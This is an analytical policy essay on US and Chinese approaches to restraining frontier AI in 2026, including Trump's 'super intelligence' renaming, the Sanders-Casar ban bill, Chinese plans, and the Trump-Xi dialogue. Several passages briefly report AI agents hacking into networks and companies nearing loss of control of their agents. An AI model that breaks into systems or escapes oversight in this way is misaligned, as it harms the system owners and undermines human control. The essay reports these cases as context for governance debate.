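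People who distrust the companies do not necessarily reach Trump's conclusion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, was as wary of Amodei as Sacks was, noting that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public. But Karpf thought unregulated competition between AI companies was likely to lead to the worst outcomes. He asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all, whereas Sacks wanted to leave the decision to the companies.

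Only the first of the three objections relies on race framing. Trump could have dropped it and still refused, on the grounds that the danger was imaginary and the companies were scheming. Politicians often give more arguments than they need, so it is hard to tell which one moved him. Amodei had asked for a slower pace, with American companies still in front. Trump rejected even that, which left very little room for a restraint pledge, since a pledge would require much more.

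### How AI became "super intelligence"

Trump had disliked the word "artificial" for some time. In his September address to the United Nations, he complained that it "makes intelligence fake", according to The Week's *‘Artificial’ or ‘super’?*. On 29 September he made the new vocabulary official policy by signing an executive order entitled "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence".

Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* reproduces the order directing federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law permits. Agencies need not alter earlier documents, so the Action Plan keeps its name. In the opening section, Trump places America "at the forefront" of the technology and describes today's systems as the start of a new era.

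The order's definition of "Super Intelligence" matters most for a pledge. As quoted in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, the order gives the term the meaning that American law already gives to artificial intelligence, which is roughly a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to pursue objectives that people have set. An email filter or a program that recommends films fits this definition, because it doesn't require a system to be smarter than a person at anything.

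Because the federal government uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, a future president who promised "not to build super intelligence" would be promising to give up all AI, including products that hundreds of millions of people use. No government would do that. The demand for a prohibition sounds equally absurd to someone who has learned the official meaning. Under this definition, an official can also truthfully say that America already leads the world in super intelligence.

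The new name could also make a weak promise sound strong. A government could announce that it had placed "super intelligence" under human control when it had only arranged some tests of chatbots. A real restraint pledge from Washington would now have to define the forbidden system by what it can do.

Trump chose the name to improve AI's image, according to Hindustan Times, at a time when many Americans blamed the technology for rising electricity prices and lost jobs. In a Quinnipiac University poll that the newspaper cites, 71% of respondents preferred stricter guardrails on AI and 73% said they would oppose a new data centre in their community. There is no sign that Trump chose the name to obstruct a pledge. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, called it "just marketing", and Simon Coghlan, who lectures on digital ethics at the University of Melbourne, doubted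 that it would stick.

Trump's order gave his science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a federal definition of SI for Congress to enact, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The adviser also had to consider whether it should replace the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence. A definition based on superhuman ability would restore the distinction that the order blurred. If Congress instead enacted one that copied the current wording, the confusion would become part of federal law.

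### What the administration accepted instead

Trump refused to slow down, but he did accept some oversight. In June 2026, before the Hugging Face attack, he had signed an executive order that set up a process for developers to show frontier models to the government before release. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* describes the process as voluntary, and Garekar notes that each company could decide whether it wanted a review.

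The same month, however, the White House banned two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for a couple of weeks because it feared that users could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. Garekar explains that officials had to rely on export control law, since the United States had no law written for AI safety. The ban concerned models that already existed. Still, the administration blocked a leading American company's best products during what it calls a race, which shows that it has no objection in principle to restraining AI companies. It prefers to decide case by case rather than commit itself in advance with a pledge.

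On 29 September, the day of the renaming order, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the joint commitment on internal controls and outside audits that Trump called "morally binding". Many of its terms respond to the summer's break-ins. It commits companies to monitor their models during training and after release, and to ensure that the models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

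The Accord comes closest to Amodei's first step. Each company promises to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, though this falls short of the continuous, employee-like access he had asked for. According to Business Standard, the signatories did not set up a common government-appointed auditor or agree on one testing method, so companies can presumably choose an auditor that suits them. They agreed to meet regularly to set standards and said it "may make sense" to turn the commitments into law later. The Accord contains nothing like the limits on the rate of progress in Amodei's second step.

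Trump also announced in September that he would form an "AI Force" and appoint a czar to lead federal AI policy. Gizmodo reported in October that he had picked Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head the force, now called the "Super Intelligence Force". The choice of an intelligence chief suggests that Trump wanted AI treated largely as a national security issue.

By November Trump had softened, at least in his language. In September he had said that a clever president was all the protection the country needed. Two months later he told CBS that he did not mind guardrails but feared coming second. This brought him nearer to Vance's 2025 view that China was the obstacle to a pause. Someone who holds that view can accept rules that barely slow America, or rules that China also follows, but not a pledge that binds only America.

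### The bill to ban superintelligence

The clearest American proposal to ban superintelligence came from Congress. Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September and presented it in more detail on 23 September.

The bill would prohibit any person or company from developing or deploying superintelligence. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) describes this ban as permanent, which makes it stricter than the conditional prohibition in the *Statement on Superintelligence*. Development of the most advanced AI below that level would pause until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules and a procedure for reviewing models. Individuals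 who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face forced dissolution, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

The sponsors seem to have had trouble deciding what to forbid. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early summary from Sanders and Casar, included any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. That would cover AGI and arguably some models already on sale. Their later release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, refers to AI that exceeds human performance across most domains. Both versions add a second test, covering any system capable of disempowering humanity, for example by overthrowing the American government. This test would let regulators act against a dangerous system without first deciding whether it was smarter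 than people in general, but they would have to judge whether it could disempower humanity before it did so.

The Sanders and Casar bill would also make it American policy to seek international agreements and use tools such as export controls to prevent anyone in the world from building superintelligence. But the domestic ban would not depend on those agreements, so American companies would have to stop even if Chinese ones did not. Anyone persuaded by Trump's argument about second place would therefore have the same objection to the bill.

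Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, speaking for themselves and not for their employers. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that people should not be playing such games. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, thought that an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the present course. Their support makes it harder to dismiss the bill as the work of people who do not understand the technology.

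The Associated Press considered the bill unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree even on milder rules. In September, ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to speed up other AI oversight bills, but Garekar found that congressional leaders had no firm plans. Trump could also have vetoed the ban if both chambers had passed it.

The bill's sponsors also lacked the support of the industry's best-known advocate of caution. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build it first. He wants Congress to require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, to pace the frontier, and to set speed limits that prevent full recursive self-improvement. The speed limits could delay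 superintelligence considerably, but Amodei does not propose to forbid it. The blogger thezvi considers this the central weakness. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he argues that Anthropic is itself racing to superintelligence in the hope of setting a good example, and so encourages its competitors to race as well.

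## China's development plans and its calls for human control

Vance's answer to Douthat, Trump's slogans and Amodei's plan for pacing all reflected a fear that China would press on with AI if America held back. Whether China would do so depends partly on what its leaders want from the technology. They have set out their ambitions in competitive industrial plans and their worries in conciliatory speeches and diplomatic proposals, so reading only one kind of source would be misleading.

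### The goal for 2030

China's long-term AI ambitions date from the *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*, which the State Council, the country's cabinet, issued in 2017. Under the plan, China was to match the world's most advanced AI by 2020, lead in some parts of the field by 2025, and become the "world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. Foreign governments and markets noticed the 2030 goal, according to *AI Policy and China*, a report from DigiChina, the American research project that translated the plan.

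The cabinet used openly competitive language, describing AI as "a new focus of international competition" and saying it wanted China to build a "first-mover advantage", eight years before the White House put "Winning the Race" on a title page. In one respect the Chinese plan fits the idea of a race better than the American one does, because it has a date and measurable targets, including a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan by 2030. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping said in a Shanghai speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026), that the core industries of the "smart economy" were already worth at least that much. If both figures cover the same industries, China reached the target about four years early, and the competition continued afterward.

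The deadline is for reaching a national ranking, not for building superintelligence. The State Council justified its haste by citing economic growth, better public services for an ageing population and national security. In describing China's strategic situation, it did not argue that the first country to build superintelligence would permanently dominate the others. It also admitted that China was behind and lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, even though the country ranked second in the world for AI papers and patents.

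A few phrases in the plan come close to describing superintelligence. The cabinet's research priorities included hybrid intelligence "where learning and reflection approach or exceed human intelligence levels". Hybrid intelligence here means people and machines working together, and it is one of eight branches of theory on the list, alongside swarm intelligence and quantum computing. The English text also contains the words "super intelligent computing", which refer to powerful computing facilities. The cabinet did not make superhuman systems a national goal, though it was willing to support research that might one day lead to them. It worried about lost jobs, invaded privacy and unsettled international norms, and promised "safe, reliable, and controllable" development, but it did not discuss AI escaping human control.

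### Adoption, chips and open models

In August 2025, a month after the White House published its Action Plan, the State Council (2025) issued guidelines for its "AI Plus" initiative, which aims to put AI into every part of the economy and society. The guidelines cover six fields: science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The proposals range from crop breeding and factory automation to companionship apps and care for the elderly.

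The headline targets are for adoption. The "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf) should exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. By 2035 China should have fully entered the era of the "smart society". The cabinet does not explain whether the percentages refer to households, companies, devices in use or something else. Since smart devices include phones and cars, China could conceivably meet both percentage targets with models no better than those of 2025.

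Neither general AI nor superintelligence appears among these targets or in the passages on research and models. The State Council does address the frontier, calling for new model architectures, more efficient training, "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters and scientists who will explore AI's "uncharted territories". Building superintelligence would require all of these, but so would building better industrial robots, and the guidelines devote much more space to industry.

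Self-reliance is another priority for China's cabinet, and American export controls are an obvious reason. The cabinet calls for breakthroughs in AI chips and the software that runs on them, and for a national computing network that uses cheap land and electricity in western China. If China made its own chips, it could still pledge to forgo superintelligence, but other countries would have less leverage to hold it to that pledge because Washington could no longer cut off its chip supply.

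China also backs open-weight models. The State Council wants open-source projects with international influence and encourages universities to give students course credit for contributing to them. *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, a related policy translated by CSET, sets the goal of a "globally leading" open-source ecosystem and calls for selecting 1,000 model enterprises. At a summit of the BRICS group of emerging economies in New Delhi, Xi proposed a shared open-source AI community, according to The Daily Jagran (2026).

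Open release would make it harder for a state to keep the second half of a restraint pledge, the promise not to let others build superintelligence. If its companies publish their best models, the state cannot control what people elsewhere build from them.

AI Plus has since become part of China's national planning. The Communist Party's proposals for the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026–2030) called for carrying out the initiative in full and taking the high ground in industrial uses of AI. This language is again competitive, but it concerns applications. When Xi mentioned the plan in Shanghai, he listed smart home devices and intelligent manufacturing as achievements alongside it.

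Neither the 2017 plan nor the AI Plus guidelines names a kind of AI that China will not build. China did accept one limit elsewhere when Xi and President Biden publicly agreed in November 2024 that AI should not have control of nuclear weapons, as MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) recounts. This agreement restricts how the two countries use AI, not what they build, and it probably required little of them, since neither had shown any wish to give AI that control. Still, it shows that both governments have been willing to rule out a use of AI publicly and jointly.

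### Warnings before Shanghai

Chinese officials have warned about uncontrolled AI for years. A memo by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that campaigns against building superintelligence, gathers the most encouraging Chinese statements. The quotations are useful, but because they were selected for being encouraging, they cannot show how typical such statements are.

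In July 2023 Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse". He wanted people to be able "to press the stop button at critical moments". This comes closer to restraint than most Chinese statements do, but it concerns stopping systems that already exist, not forgoing their development. At Davos in January 2025, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang warned that "reckless competition" among countries would lead to a "gray rhino", meaning a large and obvious danger that people ignore. He accepted that states were competing over AI and treated the competition itself as dangerous, which American officials rarely did in public that year.

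At the September 2025 Security Council debate where Kratsios dismissed existential risk, Ma Zhaoxu, China's executive vice foreign minister, said it was essential to keep AI "under human control" and to prevent weapons that operate without human intervention, according to CoinGeek's *China pushes global action on AI, lethal autonomous weapons*. He also attacked "unilateralism and protectionism", so the speech was also a complaint about American trade policy.

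China has proposed international institutions as well as issued warnings. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 supported talks at the UN on an international body to govern AI. The foreign ministry's Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 called for "a widely recognized safety governance framework", as quoted by MIRI. The same day, Premier Li Qiang called for a global framework with broad consensus as soon as possible and proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, to be based in Shanghai. A year later, Sun Xiaobo, the ministry's coordinator for AI, said that China had "advanced the implementation" of the Action Plan (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Coordinator for AI Affairs of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs*, 2026). These calls for a framework do not specify what it would forbid, and China has not proposed that it forbid superintelligence.

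At home, regulators were more specific about the danger of losing control of AI than the country's leaders were. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which a national standards committee published as non-binding guidance in September 2025, lists preventing loss of control among its principles. When Xi led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the party's top decision-making body, in April 2025, the official summary focused on self-reliance and practical applications. Xi also warned of unprecedented risks, but in general terms.

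### Xi's speech in Shanghai

According to Vaid (2026), in *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation*, Xi attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai in person for the first time on 17 July 2026. In his speech, he asked how people were to "get along with thinking machines" and called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems to ensure that AI was "always under human control". He also said that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", but did not suggest slowing AI development. He compared Chinese AI to a fine steed that gallops "with both speed and stability", whereas Zhang had used the image of a wilder animal three years earlier.

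It is unclear how closely Xi's "loss of control" matches what campaigners fear. In *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a DigiChina forum of five specialists, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, explains that "controllable" has long appeared in Chinese AI policy and can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. "Loss of control" was newer. Xi had warned about future technologies in general at a Politburo session in January 2026, but this was his first known use of the phrase about AI in particular. Arcesati thinks it probably refers to AI systems misbehaving. Xi also distinguished "inherent" risks from "secondary" ones, which may mean that he sees dangers in the design of the models as well as in how people use them.

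But she doubts that China's leaders share the international safety community's concern with alignment, or making an AI's goals match those of its makers. The day before the speech, the party's leading theoretical journal published an essay that took a broader view of human control, which included preserving human judgement and power. A promise to forgo superintelligence would not address this broader concern, because on that view a country could lose control gradually by letting machines do too much of its thinking, even if no system ever resisted correction.

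Another contributor to the DigiChina forum, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, was struck by how prominent safety had become. Chinese leaders used to leave it until the end of a speech or mention it dutifully among other topics. When Chinese models lagged behind, she writes, officials thought it enough to regulate applications and did not see existential risk as imminent. Now that the models are approaching the frontier, officials have more reason to engage with other countries' fears. Lu does not claim to know whether the change is sincere. She notes that China still imposes only modest requirements on the underlying models, which is better evidence of its priorities than a speech. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China expects those requirements to tighten, with more testing of models before release and stricter rules on what companies may publish.

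Xi also asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, presumably with American chip controls in mind. He announced that the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Li had proposed a year earlier, now existed. Along with it he offered mostly practical help: 5,000 places on training courses and seminars for developing countries over five years, application centres with regional bodies such as the African Union, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. Schaefer sees the organisation as a bid to compete with the United States over AI governance and to get developing countries to use Chinese technology. She wants to see a broader range of members before concluding that it is gaining support. China could use the organisation to host talks on dangerous systems, but Xi presented it mainly as a way to spread AI.

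### The answer to the slowdown calls

In June 2026 a foreign ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, said that AI should not "slide into an arena of confrontation", according to Xinhua's *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation* (2026). On 14 September, two days after Amodei published his essay, Guo Jiakun answered a more pointed question for the ministry. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) reports that he said "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global governance of AI, and asked all parties to promote its "open and inclusive development".

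Amodei's essay had also described a Chinese lead in AI as a "grave danger" to the world. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that the Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI. The day before Guo spoke, a senior Chinese security official published an essay accusing "certain nations" of using their advantages in AI to hinder innovation elsewhere. Beijing was unlikely to welcome a slowdown that came with tighter restrictions on its chips.

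On the four-step scale, the Chinese documents and statements fall as follows.

| Document or statement | Step | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New Generation AI Development Plan, July 2017 | Silence | Sets goals for rank and industry, with only a general promise of "controllable" AI |
| Global AI Governance Action Plan, July 2025 | Principle of human control, at most | Asks for a shared safety framework |
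| AI Plus guidelines, August 2025 | Silence | Set targets for adoption |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, September 2025 | Principle of human control | Treats loss of control as something to prevent |
| Xi in Shanghai, July 2026 | Principle of human control | Wants AI "always under human control" but names no system to forgo |
| Foreign ministry, 14 September 2026 | Refusal, in mild form | Meets a call to slow down with a call for development |
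| Foreign ministry, 15 September 2026 | Principle of human control | Calls for safeguards against AI "getting out of control" |

The entry for 14 September is the most debatable. Guo never said that China would not slow down, and one could argue that he rejected only Amodei's terms, not the idea of slowing down. The best evidence against that reading came a week later, when the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models proposed no restrictions on China and China was still not among its first signatories. China may have had other reasons for staying out, such as preferring its own initiatives.

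China also set conditions for discussing the matter with Washington. In late August, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster said the United States must first prove that its companies were subject to the same rules on safety, disclosure and audits, according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026). This closely resembles Vance's position, since each side wanted evidence of the other's restraint before considering its own.

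### Is Beijing seeking superintelligence?

Rendall and colleagues quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, who thinks the idea of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", some of whom have a commercial interest in it. They add that China is not obviously talking or acting, at least in public, as if it wanted to get there first. They also do not see the secrecy and tight technology controls that surrounded the nuclear arms race.

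The development plans support this side. A government that expected the first superintelligence to decide the fate of nations would be unlikely to focus its most prominent targets on smart devices. China's enthusiasm for open models also supports this side, since a country that hopes to be the first to have a weapon does not usually share the technology behind it.

Openness is weaker evidence than it looks, however. Publishing models suits a country that is behind, because it wins users and gives away little when the leader already has something better. Schaefer points out in the DigiChina forum that free Chinese models also make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. She says companies might stop releasing them because training is becoming too expensive to give the results away and because the models are becoming too dangerous. China's openness may therefore reflect the fact that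 its companies were behind in 2025 and 2026, and it could decline as they catch up.

Those who believe that China is seeking superintelligence point first to research institutes and companies. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2020 with government backing, is named for its aim. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) lists Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, among those explicitly aiming for superintelligence. However, the news report it cites is about AGI, which Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, had called the company's primary objective. Wu went further in September 2025, when he presented a road map to superintelligence at the company's cloud conference. Rendall and colleagues, who take a different view, refer readers to an October 2025 NBC News report headlined "China is starting to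 talk about AI superintelligence".

Wu's speech is good evidence that superintelligence is no longer a foreign idea in China, but it is much weaker evidence of the state's intentions. American companies have announced the same ambition, yet the word "superintelligence" does not appear in the White House's Action Plan, so a company's road map is not enough to show that its government is racing to superintelligence. The comparison is not exact, because the Chinese government supervises its technology companies more closely than the American government does, and Wu presumably would not have given the speech if he had expected officials to object. But a government may let executives make grand promises because they attract investment, without having a national programme to build superintelligence.

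The 2017 plan also gives some support to the view that China might pursue superintelligence. The State Council wanted to use the socialist system's ability to "concentrate forces to do major undertakings", and it gave priority to basic research that might change the direction of AI. If China's leaders decided to do so, they would have the institutions and the habit of running large state projects, but the plan does not show whether they have made that decision.

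In September 2026 the FBI and two other agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract the capabilities of American models through distillation, the training of one model on the output of another. China's commerce ministry called the charge groundless and the technique common, KPBS reports. If the agencies are right, Chinese companies are determined to keep up. But distillation requires an existing model to copy, so it's a poor way to be first to superintelligence.

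There is also little evidence of secrecy. Arcesati mentions media reports that Beijing might restrict access to Chinese open-source models, but she cannot tell whether officials fear misaligned AI or the leaking of valuable know-how. Such restrictions would be consistent with either racing or growing caution.

Some of the evidence that would settle the dispute is not public. Before the Shanghai speech, Xi's most detailed remarks on AI came in Politburo study sessions, and outsiders see only summaries. Published plans also contain little information about military research or how much computing power the state reserves for its own projects. A secret programme could exist alongside AI Plus and would benefit from the chips, power stations and engineers that AI Plus produces.

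Chip shortages make China's conduct harder to interpret. A government that wanted superintelligence but lacked the hardware might well focus on adoption for now, and its policy would look much like that of a government with no interest in superintelligence. If China began to make enough advanced chips and still put adoption first, that would support Ó hÉigeartaigh's view more strongly than any current evidence does.

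The public record better supports his side's view of China's official goals. No major Chinese plan is organised around superintelligence, and the contrary evidence comes mostly from companies and institutes. But this does not settle Vance's worry about an American pause. A country that is not racing to superintelligence may still refuse to rule it out, and no Chinese leader has said publicly that China would stop short of it, even on the condition that the United States did the same.

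Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if belief in a race takes hold, whatever its intentions are today. The security official's complaint about "certain nations" suggests that at least part of the Chinese government already sees America's lead in AI as a threat.

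## The talks between Trump and Xi on "super intelligence"

Vance and Chinese state media had each asked for evidence of the other country's restraint. Trump and Xi had chances to offer it in 2026, when they met in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. Neither wanted to slow AI down, so the meetings tested how much two rivals could agree on while both kept developing AI.

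Trump and Xi had already agreed in Beijing to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to People's Daily Online's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that officials held the first round shortly before the Washington summit.

### The Washington summit

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. Before the main talks, Trump lowered expectations, writing that SI (his administration's name for AI in general) would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is". Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) quotes both this statement and his claim that China held the same position. At the White House the same day, Xi said the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI development "always under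 human control", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

Xi also used the language of racing. According to News India Times' *China and US must hold line of no conflict, no confrontation* (2026), he said competition between the two countries should be "a race of catching up with one another" and not a wrestling match that one side wins and the other loses. He was talking about the whole relationship, not only AI. His race has no finish line or permanent winner, whereas Trump's "whoever wins AI, wins" implies both.

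After the summit, the White House said the two countries had established a dialogue on AI "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and had agreed to set up a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its own list of outcomes, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), which describes both measures in almost the same words. Officials had probably negotiated the wording together.

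The channel could be useful after an accident like those of the summer. If an AI agent that an American company was testing broke into a Chinese power company's network, Beijing might take this for an attack by the American government, and a quick explanation could stop it from retaliating. Some people have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that nobody has explained which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other. A government might also be slow to learn that a company had lost control of its agents, or reluctant to reveal what those agents could do.

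Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the preparatory talks on the channel, suggested that future discussions could also cover how to respond to uncontrollable autonomous agents and to the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). The first topic is close to what campaigners mean by loss of control. Bessent treated it as an emergency to prepare for, while supporters of a pledge want to prevent it by not building the most dangerous systems.

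In his account of the talks, Chinese foreign minister Wang Yi focused mainly on what people do with AI and said little about systems that nobody can control. He said the leaders agreed to make good use of the dialogue and to work together to prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI, according to The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026).

### Two names for one dialogue

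The White House called the talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while Beijing called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The White House also announced that both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but China did not include this in its list.

Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the new name. Asked about it, China's foreign ministry said it attached importance to the American position and "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. Two days later its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, kept to China's own term, "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue".

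The disagreement over the name probably makes little difference to the talks, since both names refer to the same technology. But the American name could lead outsiders to think the two presidents are negotiating over superintelligence. They may discuss it, but neither government has committed to doing so.

VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* contains the same confusion, using "SI" for the AI that armies already have. The article then quotes Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who doubts that people could keep control of a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". Trump and Xi have no agreement about that kind of system.

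### Bessent's speech and the new chip rule

On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", as quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to use the next meeting to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command". He also warned against illusions about their differences.

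The exchange on testing was the most substantial idea in the speech. If American and Chinese officials used similar tests, each side could better understand which models the other considered dangerous. A future agreement to stop at some level of danger would also need a shared way to measure it. But a government can share its test methods without promising to act on a model that fails.

Six days later the Commerce Department tightened its controls on advanced chips. The new rule restricts remote access to chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Companies that could not legally buy the chips had been able to pay to use them abroad. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected.

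The day before the rule came out, the United States and nine partners, including Britain, Japan and India, signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technologies and supply chains, Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* reports. The United States was therefore preparing to discuss shared risks with China while organising other countries to protect their technology.

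The chip rule restrains only China's AI development. This gives Beijing a reason to distrust joint limits, because a freeze agreed while China is short of chips could preserve the American lead. Bessent described that lead as a safety measure. He told CNBC on 20 November that Chinese models were behind cyberattacks and that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. If he is right, a slowdown would leave America less safe. But a bigger lead would not remove the danger if Amodei is right that American companies are close to losing control of their own agents.

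### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Trump told the other leaders in his speech that America opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI" and would not allow it. He called the technology "almost completely good", with "some bad elements" that needed careful management, according to Anews' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026).

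In his meeting with Trump, which lasted about an hour, Xi said the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". This account comes from Xinhua, China's state news agency, and appears in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts the two leaders' approaches, and they do differ on international rules. China wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, which Washington has repeatedly rejected. The two governments differ much less over what anyone may build. Xi did not ask for a slowdown or a limit on capability, and a government can try to build superintelligence while intending to keep it under human control. Trump accepted that some care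 was necessary.

Trump went further at a White House press conference the next day, saying that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" because super intelligence "may be too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) describes this as a new move for him and notes that he was under pressure from growing technology outages at home, which had led him to replace the White House's cyber director. He did not say what the guardrails would contain or when officials would negotiate them.

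Taken literally, a promise of guardrails contradicts a speech against "anything to control" SI. The two are easier to reconcile if Trump was mainly objecting to international bodies and expensive rules. According to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, Trump told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". A restraint pledge would not meet that condition, because investors have staked so much on ever more capable AI.

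At the press conference where Trump announced the guardrails, he also said that "whoever wins SI wins". Race framing evidently did not stop him from promising to cooperate with his main rival, although it may have limited what he would promise.

### Humans in military decisions

Bessent gave the most specific account of an agreement in Shenzhen. He told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions".

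Beijing does not appear to have confirmed this. Xinhua reported Xi's general call for human control but nothing about military decisions, and VOA found no mention of the understanding in any written statement released after the talks. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted on 28 November that neither government had explained how the understanding would work. Bessent's account is still plausible, because Chinese diplomats had already opposed weapons that operate without human intervention. But without a text recording the understanding, China could later deny having agreed to his version.

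Bessent's wording also leaves the scope unclear. "Any military decisions" would include choosing a single target, whereas "major military actions" might cover only the start of a large operation. "Involved" is equally vague, since it would include an officer who has ten seconds to approve a machine's recommendation. In September the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. Under the looser reading of Bessent's words, Hegseth could continue most of that work.

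Biden and Xi's 2024 agreement on human control of nuclear weapons was narrower, but both governments included it in their written accounts of the meeting. The evidence that China accepted Bessent's version is much weaker.

### What they agreed, and in what form

The leaders did not issue a joint communiqué on AI. The table lists what each side has claimed since September.

| Subject | Form | State of agreement |
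|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on AI's risks and benefits | Separate published lists with nearly identical wording | Both governments confirm it |
| Channel for AI incidents | Separate published lists with nearly identical wording | Both confirm it, without defining an incident |
| Use of the term "super intelligence" | American fact sheet | Beijing "respects" the American wording but does not use it |
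| Preventing misuse and abuse of AI | Wang Yi's account | A general aim, with no measures attached |
| Exchange of testing practices | Bessent's speech | An American expectation |
| Human involvement in military decisions | Bessent's interview | No public Chinese confirmation |
| "Joint guardrails" | Trump's press conference | No published content or timetable |

Only the dialogue and the channel have both governments' written support. The Chinese list also includes a memorandum on crisis communication that the two militaries will conclude "as soon as possible", but the memorandum is not specifically about AI.

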